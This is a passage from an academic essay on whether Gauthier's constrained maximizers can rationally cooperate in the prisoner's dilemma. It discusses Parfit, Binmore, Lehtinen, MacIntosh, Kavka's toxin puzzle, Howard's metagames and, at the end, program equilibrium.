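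Gauthier can concede that the transparent game is not the prisoner's dilemma and still keep much of his argument. If people can read each other well enough, and if their dispositions bind them, each has a self-interested reason to be the kind of person who cooperates with other cooperators. This partly answers Hobbes's Foole, but it doesn't help with strangers who can't read each other, or with anyone who can fake the disposition. It also isn't clear that Gauthier has found the internal constraint he was looking for, because a disposition that removes the option of defecting seems to constrain people as Hobbes's government does, only from within.

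The concession also shows where Gauthier's four-step argument goes wrong. Orthodox theorists can accept that, in the disposition game, the constrained disposition does at least as well and is rational to adopt. The problem is his third premise, that actions expressing a rational disposition are themselves rational. If the disposition settles the action, the premise is harmless, but the argument then shows only that cooperation can be rational in the disposition game. To reach a conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma, Gauthier must apply the premise to someone who can still defect and would gain by it.

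Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives an example in which the premise looks false. Two people on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. One takes to threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other, whose only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats. He manages it, but in a momentary lapse the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, he should refuse, although he knows that refusing will kill them both. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion and later changed his view. (By the time of Gauthier (2015), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, he was setting the dilemma alongside rival theories of practical rationality.)

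The example counts against the premise as a general principle, but the man with the coconut is in a much worse position than a constrained maximizer. He is about to die because of his disposition, and would have done better without it. A constrained maximizer who cooperates with another gets 2. She could get 3 by defecting at that moment, but she would have got only 1 if she had never had the disposition. Gauthier could therefore give up the general principle and still maintain that she has reason to cooperate.

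## Whether the payoffs change when people become cooperative

Suppose two prisoners have the same strategies and information as in the base game, but each now cares about being loyal to an accomplice. If they now rank the outcomes differently, they may no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, just as *Golden Balls* became a different game when Sarah preferred sharing the money. A critic could say the same of Gauthier's cooperators without mentioning Binmore's point about strategies and information. Whether the critic would be right depends on what payoffs are and on what happens to people when they become constrained maximizers.

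### One player changes, or both do

Let a player value mutual cooperation at 4 instead of 2, and leave her other payoffs alone. If both players change in this way, they face the following game:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defects on a cooperator drops from 4 to 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p* expects 4*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from defecting, so she cooperates when *p* is above one half. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each player wants to cooperate if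 assured that the other will.

If only the first player changes, the table looks like this:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection still strictly dominates for the second player. The first player can work this out, and against a defector she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium even though she has become cooperative.

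Changing one player's payoffs makes a difference if the players move in turn and that player moves second. She then answers cooperation with cooperation, because that gives her 4 rather than 3, and defection with defection, because that gives her 1 rather than 0. A first player whose payoffs haven't changed, and who knows this, cooperates and gets 2 instead of 1. So if Gauthier's farmer cared enough about returning help, and her neighbour knew this, he would help her even if he didn't care about returning help himself.

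The size of the change in payoffs also matters. If two players came to value mutual cooperation at 2.5, each would still prefer the 3 from exploiting a cooperator, so they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Payoffs as records of choice

Some economists think payoffs only record choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proved that if a person's choices are consistent in a certain way, we can infer a complete ranking of the options from them. On the revealed-preference reading that grew out of this work, preferring one thing to another just means choosing it when both are available. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) place this reading within behaviourism, which treats preferences as mere redescriptions of behaviour. They defend mentalism, the opposing view that preferences are as real as electrons and other unobservable things in physics.

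Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes and criticizes several passages in which Binmore applies the revealed-preference reading to the prisoner's dilemma. On this reading, we first ask what a player would do if he knew that the other had cooperated. If he would defect, we assign a higher payoff to defecting on a cooperator than to mutual cooperation. We then ask what he would do if he knew that the other had defected, and set the payoffs for that case in the same way. Binmore thinks it is nonsense to say that the player defects because the payoff is higher, since we made it higher because he would defect.

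A consistent player who would defect if he knew the other would cooperate, and also if he knew the other would defect, will defect when he doesn't know which the other will do. So if a consistent player knowingly cooperates, we must have written down the wrong payoffs. Suppose a constrained maximizer is certain that the other player will cooperate, and cooperates too. By this standard, she prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player, so the game was never a prisoner's dilemma.

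Rational players then defect in a prisoner's dilemma by definition, because a consistent player who cooperates doesn't count as being in one. But the definition gives nobody a reason to defect. Someone who cooperates can accept it, agree that she was playing another game, and keep cooperating.

In a passage Beckmann quotes, Gauthier complains that revealed preference leaves "no conceptual space between preference and choices". His constrained maximizer depends on that distinction, because she prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 2 and still takes 2. On Mintoff's simplified definition, she cooperates when *p* is above one half. An ordinary maximizer who values mutual cooperation at 4 cooperates in exactly the same cases. We couldn't tell from anything they do in this game which of them has the constraint and which has the unusual preference.

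We might still find a difference between them outside the game. Suppose each has cooperated with a partner who also cooperated, and a clerk then mistakenly records their choices, but not their partners', as defections. The person who values mutual cooperation at 4 is worse off. The constrained maximizer, who still ranks the outcomes as any prisoner does, is better off, though she would not have brought this about herself.

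### Why choices in a game cannot fix its payoffs

Lehtinen agrees that players should defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but he denies that this is a matter of definition. The outcome depends on what both players do, so a player's choices cannot reveal a full ranking of outcomes. Hausman (2015) points out in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* that the payoffs represent each player as preferring the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but neither player gets to choose whether the other does. In another of Hausman's examples, which Lehtinen repeats, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses. Darcy prefers acceptance, but no choice of his could show this because the decision is hers.

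This is a serious problem for the definitional argument. The game is a dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and that is one of the rankings that choices cannot reveal, since neither player can choose between those two outcomes.

Binmore can reply that he is talking about hypothetical choices, meaning what a player would do if he knew the other's action. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe such choices. But a player who already knows the other's action faces a one-person decision, unlike the players in the dilemma, who must choose without knowing it. Lehtinen thinks Binmore is therefore changing the game while analysing it, which Binmore objects to when others do it. If we may consider choices that the game doesn't offer, we could equally ask what a player would choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and she would choose mutual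 cooperation.

Lehtinen argues that we need a further principle to get from hypothetical choices to the choice in the game. Either the rule against choosing dominated strategies or the rule of maximizing expected payoff will do, and he finds the case for defection compelling. But people can violate these principles, so it is logically possible for someone to have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and still cooperate, even though the principles make that choice irrational.

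Lehtinen also thinks Binmore applies revealed preference selectively. Binmore doesn't use it to defend backward induction, the method of reasoning from the last move to the first that led Hume's farmers to lose their crops. He says that doing so would make backward induction a tautology, because any behaviour would fit if we could fill in the payoffs afterwards. Lehtinen asks why dominance should be treated differently.

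Binmore himself doesn't always infer payoffs from behaviour. He criticizes economists who explain cooperation in the laboratory by supposing that the subjects care about each other's winnings. With enough parameters, he says, we can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so the function is useful only if it predicts what people will do in new situations, and he thinks these functions don't. He also thinks it isn't useful to describe inexperienced subjects as maximizing anything. This seems right, but it allows that people may cooperate in a real prisoner's dilemma because they haven't yet learned how to play it.

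The definitional argument therefore can't settle the dispute with Gauthier. In *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality*, part of his 2015 chapter on the dilemma, Gauthier accepts that defecting maximizes each player's expected utility whatever the other does. He disagrees with Binmore only about whether this makes defecting rational. He leaves the payoffs unchanged and disputes the principle for choosing an action given those payoffs.

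### Voluntary or constrained?

A critic who rejects revealed preference can still argue that becoming a constrained maximizer changes what a person wants. MacIntosh's two interpretations of the constrained disposition differ on this point. On the mechanism interpretation, the disposition is something like a hypnotic compulsion or a very strong habit. On the preference interpretation, the person acquires a new preference for cooperating with people who share it, and this preference outweighs what she would gain by exploiting them.

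Gauthier's book supports both readings. He writes that duty overrides advantage, and that a constrained maximizer may have to act in ways that leave her worse off than if she had never joined in cooperation. This sounds like a constraint on her preferences. But he also writes that a truly honest person judges it irrational to cheat when she could get away with it, which is easier to understand if cheating would frustrate what she now wants most.

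Gauthier describes moral conduct as voluntary, rational and constrained. MacIntosh objects that cooperation produced by a mechanism would be neither voluntary nor rational, while cooperation produced by a new preference would be unconstrained. He sees no third possibility, because cooperating either expresses the agent's preferences at the time or it doesn't. He therefore thinks Gauthier has to give up at least one of the three properties.

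MacIntosh would give up the constraint. As Beckmann notes, Gauthier explicitly refuses to do this because he doesn't want to assume that people have moral preferences. MacIntosh can answer that he doesn't assume this either, since his agents begin with no concern for fairness or for each other and acquire it because having it serves their original preferences. For people who are psychologically unable to acquire it, he thinks Gauthier's argument implies that they should use the mechanism instead, though their cooperation would then be neither rational nor voluntary.

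If MacIntosh is right, nobody freely and rationally cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. People with the mechanism keep the original payoffs but don't freely choose their actions. People with the new preference do choose freely, but their payoffs are no longer those of a prisoner's dilemma.

MacIntosh's argument assumes that people act voluntarily only when they do what they most prefer. Someone who keeps an inconvenient promise might say that she would much rather have broken it, and that nothing forced her to keep it. MacIntosh would probably reply that, all things considered, she preferred to keep it. But if "preferred" means only that this is what she freely did, he has returned to revealed preference. Gauthier's account requires that she had a reason to keep the promise that was not one of her preferences.

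### Which preferences would help?

The economist Amartya Sen had already asked which preferences would get people out of the dilemma. He described two moral rankings. One is the assurance game ranking above. In the other, which is more generous, a person likes mutual cooperation best, then cooperating with a defector, then defecting on a cooperator, and mutual defection least, so cooperation strictly dominates for her. Sen suggested that people should bring each other up to have such preferences, or at least to act as if they had them.

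*Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (MacIntosh 1991) considers whether a self-interested person would have reason to adopt either ranking on her own. The generous one leaves her open to exploitation, which would give her 0 by her original payoffs. She can't add it to her old preferences, because she would then rank exploitation both above and below mutual cooperation. Keeping the old preferences and resolving to act on the others doesn't help either, because she would do better to drop the resolution once it has secured the other player's cooperation.

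The assurance ranking is safer. Suppose that players can see each other's preferences and that two people with this ranking will manage to cooperate. By the original payoffs, they get 2 each, and any meeting that includes an unchanged player yields 1 each, as in Gauthier's table of dispositions. MacIntosh concludes that they won't cooperate when they choose in secret, since each has reason to cooperate only if the other will. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so their preferences don't settle which they will choose. He also objects that they would cooperate with people who cooperate with everybody, getting 2 where an unchanged player would defect and get 3.

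MacIntosh therefore proposes a ranking that depends on what the other player is like. A person with this ranking most wants to defect against anyone who will probably defect, and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally. Her second preference is for mutual cooperation. Her third is to cooperate with people who choose as if they shared these priorities, rather than exploit them. Being exploited comes last. Knowing what such people want gives her a reason to cooperate with them without waiting for a sign of what they will do. There may still be a loophole, because two such people who each expected the other to defect would both satisfy their strongest preference by defecting. He says that a person who acquires these preferences and acts on them "straightforwardly maximizes throughout".

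He admits that puzzles remain. It isn't clear that people can change what they want by deciding to. And someone who gives up her old preferences in order to satisfy them better no longer has them when the result arrives. She changed to get 2 instead of 1, but those numbers rank the outcomes by her old preferences.

People more often change each other's preferences than their own. The philosopher Steven Kuhn has proposed that morality works by changing preferences through advocacy. If so, moral people would not be exceptions to the rule that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, because with their changed preferences they would no longer be playing one.

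The example with 4 suggests that an advocate who moves first only has to persuade the other player to value mutual cooperation, because she will then return his cooperation. If both players move at once and can see each other's preferences, he must also come to value mutual cooperation himself. Otherwise she will see that he hasn't changed and defect. A selfish advocate would do better by persuading her to adopt Sen's more generous ranking, since he could then defect and get 3.

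Making people less selfish is not enough to remove the dilemma either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may each achieve less than if they had not done so. Two people raising money for rival charities could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if neither wants any money for themselves. To remove the dilemma, advocacy has to change how they rank its particular outcomes.

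### Seeing the other player changes no payoff

Transparency does not by itself change the payoffs. Two straightforward maximizers who can see each other's dispositions exactly will still prefer 3 to 2 and 1 to 0. The 2s and 1s in Gauthier's table of dispositions come unchanged from the base game. If two people come to value mutual cooperation at 4, their payoffs have changed, even if neither can see what the other is like.

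However, being seen can matter to people in itself. In another of Sen's examples, which Lehtinen discusses, a person takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the apple when it is the only one, because taking the last one would be rude. Binmore answers that we should describe the outcomes more fully, so that taking the last apple in polite company counts as a different outcome from taking an apple. Lehtinen replies that we couldn't know to do this from the choices alone, without knowing about etiquette. Similarly, players who would be ashamed to be known as defectors might value exploitation at less than 3 when others can see what they are like. Their shame would then change the payoffs, as the court's fine does. But this depends on what the players care about, and players who feel no shame could be just as transparent.

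Transparency can also give people a reason to change their preferences, because others who see the change may treat them better. They might do so, or they might instead acquire a mechanism that leaves their preferences unchanged. So anyone who says that Gauthier's players have different payoffs needs to show that the players' preferences have changed. Binmore's objection about strategies and information doesn't need this evidence, because it applies even to transparent players whose preferences stay the same.

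## Whether a player who is still free to defect has reason to cooperate

Gauthier's farmer, who is about to move to Florida, makes two decisions. Before the harvest, she commits to returning her neighbour's help, and he helps her because he can see that she means it. A week later, she has to decide whether to help him. Orthodox game theorists accept the first decision but disagree with Gauthier about the second. By then she has nothing more to gain from her sincerity.

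### The two moments

A prisoner's dilemma between people with visible dispositions can have the same two moments. First each player takes on a disposition, which the other sees, and then each player acts.

A constrained maximizer who can still choose at the second moment is back in the base game, and the dominance argument applies to her again. If the other player cooperates, she gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Her visible disposition may be the reason he cooperates, but it doesn't make her own cooperation pay. (The second moment begins only once she can change her mind without his noticing. If he could still see the change and respond to it, she would be choosing between 2 and 1.)

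If a player can't choose at the second moment, her only choice was at the first, in the disposition game. Mintoff's statement of the prisoner's dilemma excludes this case. He says that each player faces an independent choice, so no agreement between them can literally bind. Neither player can make herself incapable of defecting, because she has nothing like the rope and sailors that restrained Odysseus.

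Gauthier therefore faces a dilemma of his own, since a player who is free seems to have reason to defect, and one who isn't free is playing another game. Someone who has come to prefer cooperating escapes the problem, but only because her payoffs have changed. (A computer program that plays on someone's behalf has no second moment of choice, since its code already determines what it will do.)

Gauthier tries to find a position between the two. His player is free to defect, but her cooperation is rational because it carries out a disposition or plan that it was rational to adopt. This is the third premise of his four-step argument. If it is true, Binmore can't answer it by saying that the game has changed, because at the second moment the players have the original actions and payoffs, and neither player's choice affects the other's.

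### Three versions of the premise

Parfit's coconut story was a first test of this premise. In it, a man who has made himself ignore all threats will die unless he gives in to one. Parfit varies the story to distinguish three versions of the premise, which differ on when a disposition has to be worth having.

On the first version, acting on a disposition is rational if one reasonably believed, when acquiring it, that it would make one's life go better. The man believed this, so he should refuse to hand over the coconut. Gauthier accepted this conclusion in his 1986 book, writing "We are unmoved".

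He later moved to a second version, which requires that one still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. Under this version, the man can hand over the coconut, because he has learned from the bomber's threat that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. But suppose the disposition had saved his life earlier, perhaps because he would otherwise have obeyed an order that would have killed him. Then it has been good for him on balance, even if it kills him today, and the second version again implies that he should refuse. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving in would not even mean a life of slavery. It is hard to see why the man should die for a disposition merely because it once saved him.

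The third version requires the disposition to be worth having at the time of acting. This gives the sensible answer in every variation, but it does not help Gauthier. As Parfit points out, being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement, but it may no longer benefit them when they have to keep it. At that point, a constrained maximizer would do better to lose her disposition just long enough to defect.

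| When the disposition must be worth having | The original coconut story | The disposition had once saved his life | Second moment of the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| When one acquires it | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Cooperate |
| Over one's life as a whole | Hand over the coconut | Refuse and die | Cooperate |
| When one acts | Hand over the coconut | Hand over the coconut | Defect |

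Both versions that support cooperation also require the man to die in at least one of the stories. Gauthier needs a principle that distinguishes the cooperator's case from that of the man on the island, and none of these three versions does.

Parfit's other main example comes from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats won't work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, but it still results from an advantageous disposition, so it is rational on Gauthier's view.

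The same point answers an argument that Gauthier made in an exchange with the philosopher David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Gauthier held that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that deterrence policies require only an intention or disposition, and that the actions are its unwelcome side effects. This reply also counts against Gauthier in the prisoner's dilemma, because the constrained maximizer's disposition succeeds by getting the other player to cooperate, and what she then does adds nothing to that success.

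### Reasons that come from a commitment

Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and did not take Gauthier's latest work into account. In *Assure and Threaten*, published that year, Gauthier turns from the dispositions people should have to how they should deliberate. He assumes that a person's aim is for her life to go as well as possible. MacIntosh (2022) notes that this means only that things are more as she wants them to be. Gauthier asks how this aim gives her reasons to act.

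The change helps Gauthier answer the charge that his cooperators aren't free. The farmer of 1994 considers whether to help her neighbour, could decide not to, and concludes that she has better reason to help. She isn't compelled by a habit or a drug. For Gauthier, being rational doesn't limit what a person can do in the way that being weak or clumsy does. She can still do anything she might do if she had enough reason.

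Gauthier defends the farmer's conclusion against an imaginary objector, who wants her to be able to give a sincere assurance but denies that she should keep it. The objector first suggests that her assurance gives her a reason to help, but a weaker one than her reason not to. Gauthier answers that a rational farmer would know this and expect not to help, so she could not sincerely say that she would. The objector then suggests that the assurance matters more when she gives it than when she has to keep it. Gauthier replies that she would know this too, so she still couldn't be sincere.

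Finally, the objector proposes that she should make herself irrational by coming to believe, falsely, that she will have sufficient reason to help, since this belief would benefit her. Gauthier admits that this position is consistent, but thinks it depends on a bad analogy with belief. A useful belief can still be false, because truth doesn't depend on how we form our beliefs. The objector assumes that actions also have an independent standard, which is whether they make one's life go best from then on. Gauthier denies this. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves one's aim, counting both the actions it selects and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it.

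Parfit argues that useful beliefs about rationality needn't be true. A demon could reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, and the belief would still be false. But Gauthier's 1994 claim is that a way of deliberating can be judged only by how well it serves the farmer's aim, so he isn't inferring that her belief is true from its usefulness. Orthodox theorists can answer that a particular action can also serve her aim well or badly, and that helping her neighbour serves it badly. Gauthier still objects that their account is self-defeating, since people who follow it successfully sometimes do worse by their own aims. Parfit doesn't regard this as an objection, because he thinks any good theory should allow that irrationality is sometimes beneficial.

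### Which assurances should she keep?

Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every assurance they give. Someone who promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that she must prepare for an important interview, should break the promise if the meeting matters little to the friend. He considers a rule that people should keep only the assurances it was rational to give. But under this rule, a buyer who offered $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50 could take it and refuse to pay, because her offer was irrationally high. Nobody who knew she reasoned like this would sell her anything.

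His solution is that keeping an assurance is rational if, when the time comes, one expects to do better by keeping it than if one had never given it. The buyer should pay, because the object is worth $100 to her and she would not have got it without making an offer. The person with the interview should break her promise.

We can apply this test to two players who have assured each other that they will cooperate. Let *P* be the probability, at the second moment, that the other player will cooperate. A player who keeps her word expects 2*P*, and without any assurances she would have got 1, so she should cooperate if *P* is above one half. This is exactly when a constrained maximizer cooperates on Mintoff's simplified definition, so Gauthier has changed his justification without changing what the player does. Orthodox theorists compare the 2 she gets if both cooperate with the 3 she could get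 by defecting now, whereas Gauthier compares it with the 1 she would have got if she had not committed herself.

The test does not support cooperation between prisoners who have never had any contact. Gauthier agrees that if nothing a person has done commits her to an action, she should do whatever will make her life go best from then on, which in the base game means defecting.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle that isolates the disputed step. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and he pays for the intention alone, so by morning you have nothing to gain by drinking. Kavka thinks drinking could not be rational. Gauthier thinks it is rational, because you end up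 better off than if you had never formed the intention. He points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a device set to pour the toxin into your mouth at eight, if that would convince the scholar. Deciding to drink it is an easier way to get the same result.

This doesn't seem to answer the objection. The person on the couch has no decision to make at eight o'clock, but someone who has only made up her mind still has to choose to pick up the glass. Gauthier has shown that it would be worth losing one's freedom for the money. His critics accept this but deny that someone who is still free should choose to make herself ill.

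### Threats, risks and the return of the coconut

Threats usually fail Gauthier's test. Suppose a woman and her neighbour maintain a lane together, and she threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops contributing. If he stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves her without a usable lane. Had she made no threat, she would have maintained it by herself, which she prefers. She therefore has no reason to carry out the threat and, knowing this, can't sincerely make it. Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence in earlier papers and calls this result personally somewhat embarrassing.

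But the test also prevents some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help has a 0.8 probability of being worth 8 to a farmer, and is otherwise worth nothing. She expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 from it, while harvesting alone is worth 5. If she is unlucky, though, keeping her word will leave her with 0 instead of 5, so under the test she is free to break it. Her neighbour can foresee this. He expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping her, since she will return his help only if she is lucky, and he gets 9 by harvesting alone, so he refuses. He would have accepted an unconditional assurance, which is worth 10 to him.

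Gauthier deals with this by letting people adopt policies. A farmer with a policy of keeping her assurances even when they turn out badly for her compares her situation with what it would have been if she had never had the policy, so past gains can make up for today's loss. A policy of making and carrying out threats can pass the same test, but not if it involves what he calls an apocalyptic threat, whose failure would bring a loss greater than the whole policy's gains.

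If Gauthier applies his test to policies, the harder version of the coconut story seems to return. A man whose policy of ignoring threats once saved his life is still better off for it on the day it kills him, since without it he would have died earlier. Excluding apocalyptic threats doesn't help, because his death today doesn't cancel the extra years he has already had. Gauthier could avoid this by applying his test only to single assurances. He would lose the risky assurances, but he doesn't need them for the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperator would then have a reason that the man on the island lacks, because she is giving the other player what he cooperated for.

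The philosopher Edward McClennen defends a closely related idea called resolute choice. A resolute person adopts a plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, even if another option would look better to someone choosing afresh. Like Gauthier, McClennen thinks she can act rationally in carrying out the plan while still being free to do otherwise.

### Do people who accept Gauthier's theory do better?

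So far both sides have assumed that people who accept Gauthier's theory get more of what they want than orthodox agents do. Barnes (1997) disputes this in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*. He distinguishes games that reward a disposition from games that reward predicted behaviour. Kavka's puzzle is of the first kind, because the scholar pays for an intention. Newcomb's problem is of the second kind, because a host puts $1,000,000 in one box only if he predicts that the player will leave behind the $1,000 in another. It is easy to turn one kind into the other. If Kavka's scholar paid according to whether he thought you would actually drink, he would be rewarding predicted behaviour.

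Barnes calls the first kind "disposition games" and includes a prisoner's dilemma among them. In his games the disposition doesn't settle the action, so they are not disposition games in the sense used above. He claims that orthodox agents do significantly better than Gauthier's followers in games that reward a disposition, and that Gauthier's followers do only marginally better in games that reward predicted behaviour.

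For Barnes, a disposition to do something is any property that tends to make a person do it. Someone can therefore be disposed to drink the toxin while having opposing dispositions and expecting not to drink it. An orthodox agent has good reason to give herself a disposition to drink, since having it would earn her a million dollars. If the disposition is real enough to convince the scholar but is outweighed by her other dispositions in the morning, she gets the money without the illness, whereas a follower of Gauthier's theory gets the money but also drinks the toxin.

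Suppose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2, defecting against a cooperator gives 3, and the other player cooperates with anyone who has some real disposition to cooperate. If an orthodox agent has such a disposition, and it prevails with probability *r* when she acts, she expects 2*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − *r*, while a follower of Gauthier gets 2. But if the other player correctly predicts actions, he cooperates only with those who will cooperate, so nobody gets 3.

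The orthodox agent's advantage disappears when she meets someone like herself. Both cooperate with probability *r*², which gives her 2. She exploits the other with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which gives her 3, and both defect with probability (1 − *r*)², which gives her 1. Her expected payoff is 1 + *r*. Unless *r* is 1, this is less than the 2 that two of Gauthier's followers would each get. She does better than they do only when she meets people more reliable than she is.

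Barnes's argument also depends on how well the player can control her own weakness of will, by which he means choosing something other than what she believes she has most reason to do. The weakness must be a disposition she deliberately induces in herself as part of a strategy. It must be strong enough to count as real when the other player examines her, but not so strong that it always prevails. Barnes suggests she could develop it through habit. He accepts that she would lose something by learning to control the strength of her resolve, though she could spread the loss over many games.

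Gauthier suggested a principle to Barnes that would rule this out: a person can rationally intend something only if she would intend it if she were perfectly rational. Barnes calls the assumption of perfect rationality a Trojan horse, because it deprives orthodox agents of the useful skill of constraining themselves through controlled weakness. This reply is fair if people have that skill. But the farmer is a poor deceiver and her neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so she probably could not arrange for her resolve to fail without his noticing that something was wrong.

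If the orthodox agent can make her resolve firm but can't arrange for it to fail, *r* is 1, and she behaves like Gauthier's follower or McClennen's resolute person. All of them cooperate and get 2, but they disagree about whether cooperating was rational. The orthodox agent thinks it was irrational, and that she was lucky, or clever, to be weak enough to do it.

### Judging each choice by the joint result

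Gauthier eventually stopped trying to show that cooperation is a better way of maximizing. *Rational Deliberation*, Hurley's review of Gauthier's collected essays, describes how Gauthier came to reject what he called the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), Gauthier argues that rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome instead of each looking for the best reply to the others. The outcome should be Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. His 2015 chapter against Binmore also rejects maximizing as the test of a rational choice.

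Efficiency alone doesn't give a player reason to cooperate, because every outcome of the dilemma except mutual defection is efficient, including the one in which she exploits a cooperator. Gauthier's theory needs the further condition that, as Hurley reports it, the prescribed strategies together produce a better result for the players than best replies do. Best replies lead to mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is the only outcome both players prefer to that. Each player is again comparing a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1, as in 1994, but now without having given an assurance. The theory therefore seems to recommend cooperation even in the base game, provided that each player can expect the other to follow it.

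It is less clear why comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection should give a single player a reason to cooperate. Both players do better if both cooperate, but neither chooses for both. A player who expects the other to cooperate can agree that 2 each is better than 1 each and still prefer the 3 she would get by defecting. The comparison resembles the question Binmore's mother asked about what would happen if everybody behaved like that. Gauthier himself warned in 1983 against inferring that a member of a group has failed because the group has, and his warning seems to apply here too.

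Gauthier's last essays suggest an answer that relies less on the payoffs. According to Hurley, Gauthier compares morality with friendship. A person who spends time with others only for what she can get out of it isn't a true friend, and misses the benefits that go to people who act for their friends' sake. Similarly, a true cooperator treats having made a promise as a reason to keep it, and doesn't weigh it by its effect on her own preferences. This would allow her a choice MacIntosh thought impossible, one that is free and rational but doesn't express what she most prefers.

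But such reasons can guide a person at the second moment only if she already recognizes them. Hobbes's Foole recognizes only his own advantage. He could accept that people with friends and promises do better than he does, and even wish to be one of them, and still ask why he shouldn't defect and take the 3 once the other player is sure to cooperate. Gauthier first tried to answer the Foole by appealing to the Foole's own advantage, but his later view seems to leave Gauthier without that answer.

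## The game of choosing programs that read each other

Gauthier left two problems about transparent players unsolved. If each player's choice depends on the other's, it isn't clear how either choice gets made. And if a player can still change her mind after the other has committed himself, it isn't clear why she wouldn't. Game theorists avoid both problems by having each player submit a computer program that reads the other player's program and then acts. This defines the transparent game exactly, so we can compare it in detail with the prisoner's dilemma.

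### Howard's metagames

If one player adopts the strategy "do what the other does" and the other adopts "do the opposite", no pair of actions satisfies both strategies. If both adopt "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both strategies, so the strategies don't determine which one occurs. The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided these problems in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) by arranging conditional strategies in levels, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

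The bottom level is the prisoner's dilemma. One level up, the second player chooses a response to each of the first player's two actions, which gives the four strategies of a player who moves second: always cooperate, always defect, copy, or do the opposite. At the next level, the first player chooses whether to cooperate or defect against each of those four strategies. This gives her 2⁴ = 16 strategies, so the payoff table has 16 × 4 = 64 cells.

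Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, works through this table and finds three equilibria. In one of them both players always defect. In the other two the second player copies, the first player cooperates with a copier, and they get 2 each. One of the first player's sixteen strategies stands out, which is to cooperate with a copier and defect against everyone else:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy | Do the opposite |
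|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates only with a copier | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

This is her best response to each of the second player's strategies, so it weakly dominates the other fifteen. If the second player expects her to use it, copying is the best reply. Howard concluded that cooperation is rational even in a one-shot dilemma, and believed that real people reason this way.

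Taylor rejects the conclusion. In a one-shot dilemma the players choose independently, and however much metagame reasoning they do, each must still cooperate or defect. Their strategies could depend on each other only if somebody enforced this, such as a referee who collected both strategies and ensured that each responded to the other as specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that players might not know which level they were on or which of them was supposed to copy, and that observing a player's intention is of little use if that player would gain by ignoring it.

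Taylor's complaint is close to Binmore's. Howard found cooperative equilibria in the metagame, which is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. But the referee needn't be imaginary, because a computer can serve as one by running both players' strategies.

### The program game

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* traces the idea of submitting programs to work by McAfee in 1984, while *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits a 1988 publication by J. V. Howard (a different Howard). Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gives the standard formulation, which relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use. Each prefers both opening it to neither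 doing so, but would most like to keep their own space and use the other's.

A program game is built on top of a base game, here the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses a program from an agreed set. Every program in the set must eventually stop and return an action, whichever program it receives as input. Let run(*p*, *q*) be the action that program *p* returns after reading program *q*. If the first player submits *p* and the second submits *q*, the outcome map gives the resulting pair of actions:

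outcome(*p*, *q*) = (run(*p*, *q*), run(*q*, *p*))

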